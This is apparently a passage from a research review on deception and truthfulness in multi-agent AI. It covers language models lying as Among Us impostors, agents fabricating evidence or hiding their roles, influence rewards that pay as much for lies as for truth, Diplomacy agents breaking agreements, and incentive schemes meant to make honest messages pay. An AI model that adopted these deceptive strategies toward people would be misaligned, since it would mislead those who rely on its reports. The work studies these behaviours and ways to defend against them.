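Language models can play the impostor without further training. O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023) tested them in a text game with one killer. In 18 of 24 comparisons between two models, the more advanced model was the more effective killer, apparently because it argued better.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 in every role for *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, and used another model, Gemini, to classify the deceptive remarks. Nearly all were equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Outright falsehoods were rare, and no type of deception predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which they interpret as a response to suspicion. But those games also tend to have more meetings, and therefore more talk of every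 kind.

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, found almost the opposite. They rebuilt Among Us in Minecraft, where agents see images and move through a three-dimensional world. The table covers their first 192 games, in which GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B played every role.

| Share of deceptive remarks | Milkowski and Weninger | Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 1.4% |
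| Falsification | 2.2% | 91.8% |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Unclassified | 6.0% | – |

Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Ahn and colleagues count hedged speech as concealment. Counting it as equivocation instead would raise the equivocation share only to about 8%. The studies also used different models, and half of the impostor setups in Minecraft included suggested tactics with worked examples. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages plain lies but not vagueness. That may be true of Llama 3.2, but the Minecraft results show that it doesn't hold for all language models.

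It's also unclear whether talking well mattered much in Minecraft. The acts most strongly correlated with an impostor's victory were killing when no witness was near (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). The correlation was 0.16 for accusing someone else and about zero for giving a false alibi. But impostors win mainly by killing, so an unseen kill brings victory closer whether or not it deceives anyone. Crewmates won by voting out both impostors in only 7 of the 192 games, so the impostors had little need to lie well.

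Models are also hard to rank by how well they deceive or detect deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play 2,054 games of *Among Us* and gave each model two chess-style ratings, one based on its wins as an impostor and one on its wins as a crewmate. Models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks had much higher impostor ratings than the others but similar crewmate ratings. The researchers conclude that progress in AI favors deception over detection. Across the 12 models that Ahn and colleagues compared, however, good impostors were usually good crewmates too. Neither study's measures isolate deception or detection, because impostors can win by killing efficiently and crewmates by finishing their chores.

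### Games whose rules reward deceit

In Among Us, an impostor that told the truth about its role would nearly always lose. A model's lies in that position show that it can play the role, and perhaps how well, but not whether it would deceive anyone when the task doesn't require it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave their models only the rules, without examples or encouragement to lie, and describe the deception that followed as emerging naturally. But the rules set a goal that requires concealment, and the impostor's list of possible actions included "Fake Task". The models' training data probably also included descriptions of the game.

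Players whose roles don't require deceit are more revealing. Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates to expose the impostor, but the crewmates often made up evidence against it. One might report seeing Green leave the room where the body lay, whether or not it had. The speaking reward depended on whom the listeners suspected, so a false sighting of the real impostor earned as much as a true one. Such a message helps the others identify the killer by misleading them about what the speaker saw. The researchers think this habit could be dangerous outside the game.

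The neutral green soldier in the game about the general gained nothing from either side's victory and received no bonus for hiding its role. It behaved openly at first, but acted less and less like a green soldier during training. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pass itself off as green, so blue became hostile to anyone who looked green. If they are right, green learned to hide its role because looking green drew blue's hostility.

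## Rewarding agents for influencing others

Sarkar and colleagues rewarded crewmates for messages that moved the other players' suspicion toward the impostor. A more general method rewards an agent whenever its messages or actions change what other agents do, whatever the change. Researchers introduced this influence reward to get self-interested agents to start coordinating and communicating.

### Why agents may never start talking

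At the start of training, the receiver gains nothing by listening because the messages carry no information, and the sender gains nothing by making them informative because the receiver ignores them. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains why agents can remain stuck this way even when they share a reward, although the receiver could gain by listening as soon as the messages became slightly informative by chance.

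Suppose the prize in the two-door game is behind the left door 70% of the time. A receiver that ignores the sender and always opens the left door earns 0.7 per round on average. If the sender begins to favor Y when the prize is on the right, hearing Y makes the right door more likely to hold the prize. But the left door remains the better choice until the sender picks the matching symbol more than 70% of the time. Below that level the receiver gains nothing by listening, and if it doesn't listen, the sender has no incentive to improve.

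Programmers often add a small bonus for varied behavior so that agents keep exploring. This bonus makes the deadlock worse by pushing the messages back toward randomness.

### Paying for a change in behavior

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tried to break the deadlock from the sender's side. After each message, their training program calculates how the listener would have behaved if only the message had been different, much as Lowe and colleagues do to measure listening. It then averages the listener's action probabilities over the possible messages, weighting each message by how likely the sender was to send it.

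The influence of a message m is the distance between the listener's behavior after m and its average behavior:

c(m) = Σ p(a | m, o) log₂ [p(a | m, o) / p(a | o)]

The sum runs over the listener's possible actions a, and o is everything the listener observes except the message. This distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 if the listener would have acted the same way whatever it heard. With several listeners, the program adds up the influence on each. The sender's total reward is αe + βc, where e is its ordinary reward from the game and the researchers choose the weights α and β. Jaques and colleagues prove that the average of c over the sender's messages is the mutual information between message and action.

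Take the original two-door game, where the prize is equally likely to be behind either door. Suppose the receiver opens the left door with probability 0.9 after X and 0.1 after Y, and the sender uses both symbols equally often. On average the receiver opens the left door half the time, so the influence of X is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

and the influence of Y is the same. The location of the prize doesn't appear in the calculation, so three very different senders earn the same influence reward from this receiver.

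| What the sender does | Influence per message (bits) | Information about the prize (bits) | How often the receiver finds the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends the true symbol | 0.53 | 1 | 90% |
| Always sends the false symbol | 0.53 | 1 | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.53 | 0 | 50% |

If the sender used X only one time in ten, sending X would earn it 1.79 bits and sending Y only 0.04, because the rarer symbol moves the receiver further from its average behavior. The reward therefore pushes the sender toward using both symbols equally often, but not toward matching either symbol to a particular door.

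The table holds the receiver's responses to messages fixed. A receiver that keeps learning will reverse its responses to a consistent liar. It will stop responding to a sender that chooses messages by coin toss, and that sender's influence will fall to zero. Any pressure toward informative messages comes from the receiver's learning.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two computer games in which five agents earn one point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river some distance from the orchard. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, so picking them too fast destroys the supply. Everyone does better if the agents cooperate, but each can gain by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to the others.

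The researchers tried three versions of the reward. In the first, agents earned it by influencing others through their movements. In the second, each agent could also send symbols, and the reward went to the part of its network that chose the symbols. Both versions required access to the other agents' networks. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' movements and used its predictions to estimate its influence on the agents it could see.

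The table gives the agents' combined reward at the end of training. Inequity aversion, a method from earlier work by Hughes and colleagues, penalizes an agent when its reward differs too much from the others', so agents must be able to see one another's rewards.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-interested learning | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through movements | 190 | 1,073 |
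| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat ordinary learning, though none beat inequity aversion in both games. The fairest comparison for messages is with agents that had the same channel but no influence reward. Those agents learned more slowly and earned less for most of training. A combined score can be high even when one agent prospers at the others' expense, so the researchers also multiplied the scores by a measure of equality, and the influence agents still scored higher.

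Gains were smaller in later tests. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, found that agents rewarded for influence did only marginally better than ordinary learners in Cleanup. The influence agents did about as well as agents with a curiosity reward, which is given for reaching situations the agent failed to predict and has nothing to do with other agents. In Harvest, most methods did about equally well. Heemskerk (2020), in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested related rewards in both games and found no conclusive effect, but didn't tune the settings.

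These results don't refute the original ones. Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues phased in the influence reward over up to 350 million steps in some runs. The agents in Xiang's experiment influenced each other by moving rather than by sending symbols, so Xiang and colleagues didn't test the original result about messages.

### Did the influential messages carry information?

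In the clearest example of an informative signal, an agent signaled through its movement rather than through symbols. In one run of Cleanup, only one agent had the influence reward. It moved only when it was going after an apple, while the others wandered about as they waited for apples to appear. When it set off, a nearby agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view. When it stood still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. This wasn't cheap talk, because an agent that walked toward an apple that wasn't there would have wasted its own time.

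Jaques and colleagues offer three kinds of statistical evidence about the symbols. One is that the influence agents' symbols matched their own actions more consistently than did the symbols of agents without the influence reward. This evidence is weak because symbols and actions came from shared layers, which produced such consistency as a by-product in Lowe and colleagues' experiment. However, the comparison agents had shared layers too.

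The researchers also measured the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another's next action. It was almost zero without the influence reward. With the reward, it was high only when influence was at or above its average, which happened in less than a tenth of time steps. Jaques and colleagues infer that listeners responded only when a message was worth acting on. But the test is partly circular, because influence already measures how strongly actions depend on messages, so selecting moments of high influence tends to select moments when the two are related.

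The best evidence that the messages helped listeners is that agents that responded more to messages also tended to earn more. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This could also happen if some settings produced better learners, which collected more apples and made more use of the channel. Researchers could separate these explanations by scrambling the messages of trained agents and checking whether the listeners then earned less.

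The results also do not show that self-interested senders become informative. In Cleanup, the best setting gave apples no weight in the reward for messages (α = 0), so agents moved in their own interest but chose messages only to influence others. An agent trained this way has no reason to hide an apple from its competitors, which removes much of the conflict of interest from its communication. In Harvest, apples did count toward the reward for messages, but influence had nearly five times their weight.

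### Useful messages can still be false

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might influence others harmfully through its movements, for example by blocking a path so that they have to go around it. They argue that messages are safer because a listener can ignore them. The listener acts to increase its own reward, so it will respond to a message only if doing so helps it. They therefore expect influential messages to contain useful information.

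Noukhovitch and colleagues object that communication and manipulation can't be told apart by measuring influence. Researchers who treat more influence as better communication risk mistaking one agent's exploitation of another for success. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the related point that the reward doesn't depend on whether influence benefits the influencer or its targets.

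The argument about free listeners holds if they keep learning and can see whether following a message harms them. They will then stop responding to messages that leave them worse off on average. Blumenkamp and Prorok's teammates were frozen, so they couldn't learn to do this. The selfish agent's false messages changed where they went, so an influence reward would have rewarded those lies. The client in Ying and colleagues' bidding contests couldn't learn to ignore harmful messages either, because it never found out whether the winning bidder kept its promises.

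Even a listener that learns well has only limited protection. In the example of the seller and the buyer, if the buyer buys every item the seller calls "good" and no others, the buyer's choice depends entirely on that word. The average influence then depends only on how often the seller says "good".

| Share of bad items the seller calls "good" | Average influence (bits) | Information about the item (bits) | Buyer's average reward |
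|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| 1/6 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.3 |
| 1/3 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| 2/3 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the buyer does better by trusting the seller's word than by ignoring it, so it has good reason to keep listening. But a seller that calls a third of its bad items "good" has the same influence as an honest one, and a seller that does so for a sixth of them has slightly more. An influence reward would therefore encourage an honest seller to start lying, even if the seller earned nothing from sales. Once the seller said "good" half the time, both words would earn the same influence reward whatever the item was, so the reward would give it no reason to keep using "good" for good items.

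Jaques and colleagues add that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would lose influence over time, but that this might not hold for agents that meet only once. Repeated meetings may not be enough to prevent lying, though. The seller meets the same buyer every round, and its lies still become more common, because the loss of trust comes later and affects true and false messages alike. A sender would have to learn that lying now reduces its influence later. That is easier if the listener remembers earlier messages and reacts during the same game, as agents with memory could.

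Jaques's argument also covers only the listener's interests. The messages that some receivers exploited on the circle strongly influenced those receivers. If the sender had been rewarded for influence, training would have pushed it to keep supplying the information that the receiver used against it. Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend checking that both agents gain, which would reveal this problem.

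In a small experiment, Jaques and colleagues trapped one agent in a box that another agent could open. An ordinary learner never opened it, but an agent with the influence reward did so in 88% of trials, because freeing the trapped agent greatly changed what that agent could do. The apples in this game never ran out, so the freed agent wasn't a competitor. The reward produced a helpful act because, in this setting, the most influential thing the agent could do was also helpful.

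### Separate rewards for speaking and listening

Eccles and colleagues tackled the original deadlock differently, by encouraging each side to use the channel even if the other didn't. They studied only agents that share a reward.

Their bias for speaking encourages messages that vary across situations but are fairly predictable within each one. If H(M) is the uncertainty about which message the sender will send, and H(M | x) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows what the sender has experienced, x, then the mutual information between message and experience is

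I(M; x) = H(M) − H(M | x)

Rewarding this quantity directly led to poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues instead rewarded a high H(M) and kept H(M | x) close to a target, typically around half its maximum. This left the messages somewhat random, which made it easier for the sender to switch codes during training.

The bias for listening rewards the receiver for acting differently than it would if the messages were blank. The reward is the sum of the absolute differences between the receiver's action probabilities with the actual messages and with blank ones. It resembles the influence reward, but the receiver gets it for being influenced.

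The researchers first tested the biases on a task that required adding two digits. The speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols. The listener saw the symbol and a digit of its own, and both agents earned 1 if the listener named the total. Without communication, they could average at most 0.1. The table shows how many of 50 runs ended with an average reward above 0.2, and the average reward in those runs.

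| Extra reward | Successful runs | Average reward in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Influence, paid to the speaker | 0% | – |
| Listening | 88% | 0.92 |
| Speaking | 98% | 0.99 |
| Both speaking and listening | 100% | 0.98 |

The influence reward didn't help, because the speaker never gained any influence. When the listener ignores every symbol, every symbol has zero influence, so the speaker has nothing to learn from. Even if the listener did respond, the speaker could maximize its influence without looking at its digit, as the coin-tosser did with the two doors. Eccles and colleagues give this second problem as the natural reason for the failure.

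It's less clear why the same reward worked in Cleanup and Harvest. Perhaps the shared layers of the agents' networks made their symbols slightly predictive of their movements before any agent responded to them, whereas the speaker in the sum task had no movements to predict. This explanation is incomplete, because the influence reward also brought no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt, where both agents moved.

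In Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but can't reach it. The other can reach it but has to search the tunnels unless its partner tells it where to go. Eccles and colleagues counted a run as successful if it earned more than any of 50 runs without a communication channel. The share of successful runs was 28% with a channel alone, 64% with the listening bias, 84% with the speaking bias and 94% with both. Many pairs still settled on a crude code. In a typical run, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the other three.

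To check that the collector was listening, the researchers replaced the finder's messages with a constant symbol that usually indicated a particular tunnel. In the typical run, the collector then reached that tunnel in about 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when it received the finder's own messages. The replacement symbol was sent regardless of where the treasure was, so the test also shows that a trained listener will follow a false message.

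Neither bias requires messages to be true. A speaker that consistently names the wrong tunnel satisfies the speaking bias, and a listener that follows it satisfies the listening bias. Eccles and colleagues warn that both biases could be harmful when interests differ, since they make an agent easier to exploit. The listening bias also weakens the safeguard that Jaques and colleagues rely on, because a listener rewarded for responding loses that reward when it ignores useless messages. Eccles and colleagues think the danger may be limited, since the biases mainly serve to get communication started. A designer could then remove them, but agents with different interests, such as a seller and a buyer, would face the same incentives as before.

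### Influence as a way to explore

*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) builds on Jaques's influence reward but uses it to help groups of agents explore. The new reward encourages agents to influence one another towards unfamiliar situations, which they can do through a message channel. In a game called Consume/Explore, where agents choose between collecting a known reward and looking for a better one, agents with the new reward and the channel did better than agents without them.

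This reward depends on the novelty that influence produces, not on influence alone. It doesn't depend on accuracy, so a message that sent another agent to an unexplored corner in search of food could earn the reward whether or not there was any food there.

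## Ways to make truthful messages pay

An influence reward is as large for a false message as for a true one with the same effect on the listener. Designers who want truthful messages have to penalize lies, change the sender's circumstances, or change what its training rewards.

### Checks and fines

The seller earns 1 by calling a bad item "good" to a trusting buyer and 0 by calling it "bad". Suppose an inspector exposes a false "good" with probability d and fines the seller an amount F each time. A lie then earns 1 − dF on average, so it stops paying when

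dF > 1

If the inspector catches 30% of lies, the fine must exceed 1/0.3 = 3.33, more than three times what a lie earns.

Inspectors make mistakes, which limits how large the fine can be. If the inspector wrongly condemns a fraction e of true "good" messages, a seller with a good item earns 1 − eF by describing it correctly, and stops doing so once eF exceeds 1. With d at 30% and e at 10%, only fines between 3.33 and 10 make honesty the better choice for both kinds of item. If the inspector condemned true and false messages equally often, no fine would work.

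A seller that reasons about averages treats a small chance of a huge fine like a large chance of a small one with the same average, but a seller that learns by trial and error may not. Suppose a lie earns 1, the inspector catches 1% of lies, and the fine is 150. Lying then loses 0.5 on average, but a seller that tells 50 lies has a 61% chance of never being fined, and by then it may have a strong habit of lying.

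Checks also cost something, and buyers have no reason to pay for them when sellers are honest. Suppose the buyer can spend 0.05 to find out for certain whether an item described as "good" is bad. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of such items are bad, which means the seller is lying about more than roughly 3.5% of its bad items. Below that level, the buyer is better off not checking, so lying becomes profitable again. An outside inspector avoids this problem if it keeps checking even when lies are rare.

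The trigger for the fine also matters. If the buyer has already learned to ignore the seller, there are no sales, so a fine for false sales never applies. A fine for false statements still applies, so the seller learns not to call bad items "good". The word becomes reliable, and a buyer that occasionally tries a purchase can discover this.

A receiver that sees some of the facts for itself is harder to steer, even without fines. Lin and colleagues tested this in a small grid where the sender wanted the receiver to collect red apples and the receiver wanted green ones. Only the sender always knew where both kinds were. The sender got less reward when the receiver could see its own position, and even less when the receiver could also see the green apple.

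### Paying for agreement when nobody can check

When a report can't be checked against the truth, peer prediction compares it with a second report. Suppose two inspectors, Alice and Bob, examine each of the seller's items, 40% of which are good. Each judges correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the buyer paid them whenever they agreed, honest inspectors would be paid for 82% of items, but inspectors who both always said "good" would be paid for all of them.

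The correlated agreement mechanism fixes this by subtracting a point when Alice's report matches Bob's report on the previous item, which should contain no information about the current one. Suppose Bob called the last item "bad" and calls this one "good". If Alice says "good", she earns 1 − 0 = 1. If she says "bad", she earns 0 − 1 = −1. If Bob said "good" both times, Alice earns 0 whatever she says.

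| Alice's reports | Bob's reports | Agreement on the same item | Agreement with Bob's previous report | Alice's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Always the opposite | Honest | 0.18 | 0.49 | −0.31 |
| Always "good" | Honest | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Always "good" | Always "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the opposite | Always the opposite | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

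If Bob reports honestly, Alice earns the most by reporting honestly too, and reports that ignore the items earn nothing. But two inspectors that both reverse their reports earn as much as two honest ones. Payments based only on reports can't distinguish these cases, but knowing one more fact, such as that bad items are more common than good ones, makes it possible.

These averages assume that each inspector keeps to one strategy. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, asked what happens when both inspectors are still learning. Each round, their agents choose one of four strategies: report honestly, report the opposite, always say "good" or always say "bad".

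Feng and colleagues proved that "no regret", a common standard of competence for learning agents, does not guarantee honesty. An agent meets this standard if, in the long run, no fixed strategy would have earned it more per round against the reports its partner actually made. They showed that for any payment rule that uses a fixed number of past rounds, some pair of no-regret learners never becomes truthful. In their counterexample, the agents follow a sequence of "good" and "bad" reports that they chose in advance without looking at the items. Since neither agent's reports contain any information, honesty would not have earned either of them more.

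They then proved a positive result for a narrower family of learners, which choose among the four strategies according to the total each would have earned so far. Always saying "good" can't build up a lead, because it loses in the next round each point it gains for matching Bob's current report. Its total stays between −1 and 1, as does the total for always saying "bad". The totals for honesty and reversal always sum to zero, so one rises only when the other falls. Once both agents have a large total for honesty, each is more likely to report honestly, which raises the other's total for honesty further. The same feedback led the urn learners to settle on a code.

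The agents must also exploit a lead strongly enough. Let q(x) be an upper limit on the probability that an agent picks some other strategy when its best one leads by x points. Feng and colleagues require that

∫₁^∞ q(x) dx < ∞

A limit that falls like 1/x² satisfies this condition, but one that falls like 1/x doesn't. When the condition holds, the agents eventually either both report honestly in every round or both reverse every report. Otherwise, the probability of choosing the leading strategy still approaches 1, but the agents may keep departing from that strategy at ever longer intervals. The 2022 version lacked the condition, which Feng and colleagues added in a later correction.

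Their simulations don't confirm the theorem, because the program generated signals that violated one of the theorem's assumptions and also counted pairs that settled on the same uninformative strategy as successes. The theorem covers pairs of agents with two possible signals. It assumes that each agent knows what all four strategies would have earned, whereas most reinforcement learners see only the reward for what they did.

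Peer prediction also assumes that the inspectors care only about the payment. Suppose Alice earns 1 from each sale, as the seller does, and the buyer buys whatever she calls "good". When she thinks an item is bad, she earns about 0.53 more in payments by reporting honestly than by lying, so the buyer would have to multiply the payments by about 1.9 to make up for the lost sale. Even then, two inspectors that always said "good" would have no reason to stop while the buyer trusted them, because an inspector whose partner always says "good" receives a payment of 0 for any report.

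### Language models that grade one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to language models. One model answers questions, and three others label each answer correct or incorrect. The rewards depend only on these labels, so the method needs no answer key.

For each pair of labelers, the program divides the questions into two groups and counts the combinations of labels in each. If both labelers call an answer correct a times and incorrect d times, and they disagree b times one way and c times the other, the score for that group is the determinant

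ad − bc

The payment is the product of the two groups' scores, added up over all partners. Suppose each group has four questions, and two honest labelers agree that two answers in each are right and two are wrong. Each group scores 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, so the payment is 16. If one labeler calls every answer right, each group scores 0, so the payment is 0.

Chen and colleagues proved that a labeler maximizes its expected payment by reporting its own judgment, whatever strategies the others use. The proof assumes that the questions are similar, that each labeler treats all of them the same way, and that the labelers' errors are independent given the right answer. The last assumption is doubtful for language models. Two of the three labelers are built on Alibaba's Qwen models and two were developed by DeepSeek, so they may share misconceptions, and the payment rule would count a shared mistake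 as evidence of the truth.

A second proof shows that the labelers converge to a truthful equilibrium if their policies start and stay near a truthful policy. It doesn't show that labelers with a habit of lying would become honest.

The method adjusts the probabilities of the models' labels over ten rounds of payment, without retraining the models. The table compares the accuracy of the labelers' majority vote with that of the best of four simpler ways of choosing answers.

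| Test | Best simpler method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The weaker labelers improved most, with one going from 42% to 69% on MMLU. On GPQA, however, even the improved score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so agreement among models that don't know the answer helped little.

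None of the models gained anything from a wrong label, so the experiment tested how well they pool their knowledge, not whether the payments could keep a labeler honest when it had a reason to lie.

### Binding the sender to a policy

Suppose the seller could bind itself in advance, in a way the buyer can see, to calling exactly two-thirds of its bad items "good", the most at which the buyer still breaks even by trusting the word. The seller would then sell

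0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8

of its items, twice as many as under full honesty. To give the buyer a definite reason to buy, it would lie very slightly less often.

Economists call this problem Bayesian persuasion. Commitment keeps the word "good" informative, but the buyer gains almost nothing from the information, and most of the bad items still sell. Commitment leads to full honesty only if the sender would choose full honesty. In the Crawford-Sobel model the sender would, because vagueness hurts the sender as much as the receiver, but the seller would rather commit to partial honesty.

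Ordinary learning had left Lin and colleagues' recruiter ignoring the professor's letters. To reach the committed seller's outcome instead, the researchers added an "obedience constraint" to the professor's training, which penalizes any policy whose recommendations the recruiter would do better to disregard. In its standard form, for a recommended action a and any alternative a′,

Σ P(s) φ(a | s) [u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≥ 0

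where P(s) is the probability of state s, φ(a | s) is how often the sender recommends a in that state, and u is the receiver's reward. For the seller's "good", this is just 0.4 − 0.6q ≥ 0, where q is the share of bad items it lies about.

With the constraint, the agents reached the equilibrium that is best for the professor. In theory, the professor then recommends every strong student and just under half of the weak ones. The professor earns nearly 2/3 per student, and the recruiter earns barely more than 0.

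The designer can demand more honesty by requiring that the receiver gain at least a margin ε. In the market, a margin of 0.1 per round would lower the seller's most profitable share of lies from two-thirds to one-half, and a margin of 0.4 would eliminate lying. The professor's letters also became more honest as Lin and colleagues increased the margin, or the penalty for falling short of it, until they were almost fully honest.

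This restraint came from a constraint that uses the recruiter's rewards, not from the professor's own reward. A professor free to choose its learning rule would gain in the short run by dropping the constraint, and a recruiter that meets the professor after training can't tell whether the professor was trained with it. Lin and colleagues point out that without a working reputation system, a sender could announce a respectable policy and use an exploitative one.

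Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, extended the problem to ordinary language. Their professor and recruiter are language models, the state is a written description of the student, and the message is a whole letter. The method searches for better prompts instead of retraining the models. A prompt might, for example, tell the professor how much detail to include. Li and colleagues report that the method reproduces the standard theoretical results and finds effective strategies in longer dialogues, including a courtroom scene. Because it optimizes persuasion within the limits of what a rational reader would accept, a sender that uses it well will still omit or blur information when the reader can't penalize it for doing so.

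### Meeting again

A sender that can't commit to honesty in advance may still tell the truth if it interacts with receivers repeatedly. Suppose a buyer learns what an item was worth after each purchase. It buys whenever the seller says "good", but stops buying forever after the first lie. The lie earns the seller 1 now and costs it 0.4 in every later round, so honesty pays if the seller expects at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 later rounds. If the seller meets a new buyer each time, and a lie has only a 30% chance of ruining its reputation, it must expect more than eight later rounds for honesty to pay.

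If the buyer refuses to buy for just three rounds after a lie, the seller loses 1.2 on average, which is more than it gained by lying. The buyer loses just as much if the seller would have been honest in those rounds, so a buyer that cares only about its next purchase won't refuse.

A patient receiver can demand more honesty than a committed sender would offer. Even if the professor's letters were worth following, the recruiter could refuse to hire anyone until the professor revealed more. Lin and colleagues treat this strategy as an obstacle because they are designing the sender, but it is a useful defense for the receiver.

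All of this requires a receiver with memory, which many of the learners in these experiments lack. It also requires a sender that can connect a later punishment with the lie that caused it.

There is evidence that sanctions work among capable agents in Diplomacy, where every player's moves become public at the end of the turn. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues let agents make agreements about their joint plans. Agents that could negotiate outperformed those that couldn't, but agents that broke their agreements gained an advantage over those that kept them. When the other agents were inclined to sanction anyone who broke an agreement, this advantage shrank dramatically and communication became mostly truthful. These agreements had a fixed meaning and breaches were easy to detect. It would be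 much harder to punish vague promises or lies about things that stay hidden.

### Rival senders

A receiver with several advisers may be able to play them off against one another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system prefers better treatments but also favors its sponsor's drug.

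Suppose half of all patients need drug A and the other half need drug B. The doctor earns 1 when a patient gets the right drug. Each adviser also earns 1 when the patient gets the right drug, plus 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

| What the doctor prescribes | Doctor | Adviser for A | Adviser for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A or B at random | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
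| The right drug | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With only the first adviser, the doctor might learn nothing, since that adviser does best when every patient gets A. But the two advisers' rewards always average exactly 1 more than the doctor's, because each prescription gives one adviser or the other a bonus. So whenever the doctor earns less than 1, the advisers average less than 2, and at least one of them would gain by switching to honest advice, which means the outcome can't be an equilibrium.

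The general version doesn't require the biases to cancel perfectly. It assumes that some weighted average of the advisers' rewards, plus a constant c, stays within ε of the user's reward for every action a and state y:

| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

Collina and colleagues proved that, in every equilibrium, the user then does at most 2ε worse than with a single adviser that shared the user's goals. When the user consults all the advisers, the proof also assumes that this ideal adviser could convey the best action. If the user instead tests the advisers and picks the one that would serve best, the guarantee holds without this assumption.

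Adding advisers doesn't help if they all have the same bias. In a market where every adviser earns 1 from any sale, whoever makes it, any weighted average of the advisers' rewards is the same for a good item as for a bad one. The buyer gains 1 from a good item and loses 1 on a bad one, so the best approximation of the buyer's rewards is off by 1. A guarantee of coming within 2 of the ideal rules nothing out, because the buyer's rewards only range from −1 to 1.

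To test whether the assumption is realistic, the researchers prompted a language model in 100 slightly different ways to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They compared these judgments with those of a "user", which was the same model with the original prompt. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. In the same test with people's average movie ratings, the reduction was about 75%. However, these tests measured the average error, while the theorem concerns the largest error over all actions and states. Rewording a prompt also isn't much like a commercial bias, which could push all the systems in one direction.

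The researchers also computed equilibria of small games with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees and often better, and in most cases gained a lot from the addition of a second adviser. The simulated advisers calculated their best replies exactly, so the results don't show that advisers learning by trial and error would reach these equilibria. An equilibrium also doesn't rule out collusion, because it means only that no adviser could gain by changing its strategy alone.

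The theorem also depends on commitment, meaning that each adviser fixes its way of conversing and the user knows it before asking anything. Collina and colleagues think this fairly describes current AI models, whose weights don't change between conversations. They add that conversations with agents that remember and adapt would be closer to cheap talk.

### Sharing the reward

A designer who trains both sides can remove the conflict of interest by giving each agent the sum of both rewards. In the seller's market, selling a good item is then worth 2 in total, and selling a bad item is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as no sale. A buyer trained on the total therefore loses nothing by buying every item unseen. The pair earns 0.8 per round, the same as with full honesty.

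The seller no longer has a reason to lie, but it still has no reason to tell the truth. An owner who looks only at the buyer's account will see an average loss of 0.2 per round. Honesty becomes valuable only if bad sales lower the two agents' combined total. If the buyer lost 2 on a bad item instead of 1, each bad sale would lower that total by 1, and both agents would gain from an accurate description.

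### Keeping reward out of the messages

Another approach leaves the agents with separate interests but stops those interests from shaping what they say. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a separate message module. One part turns the agent's observation xᵢ into a message mᵢ. Another part tries to reconstruct that observation from the whole list of messages, m, that the agents have just sent. The module's training maximizes

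log P(xᵢ | m) − D(Q(mᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ P(mᵢ))

The first term is high when the messages make the observation easy to reconstruct. In the second, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also defines the influence reward. This term keeps the agent's choice of messages, Q, close to a fixed distribution, P, in which every symbol is equally likely.

This formula doesn't include the agent's reward, and the training program blocks the learning signals from that reward before they reach the module. False messages would therefore not become more frequent, however much they increased the agent's reward.

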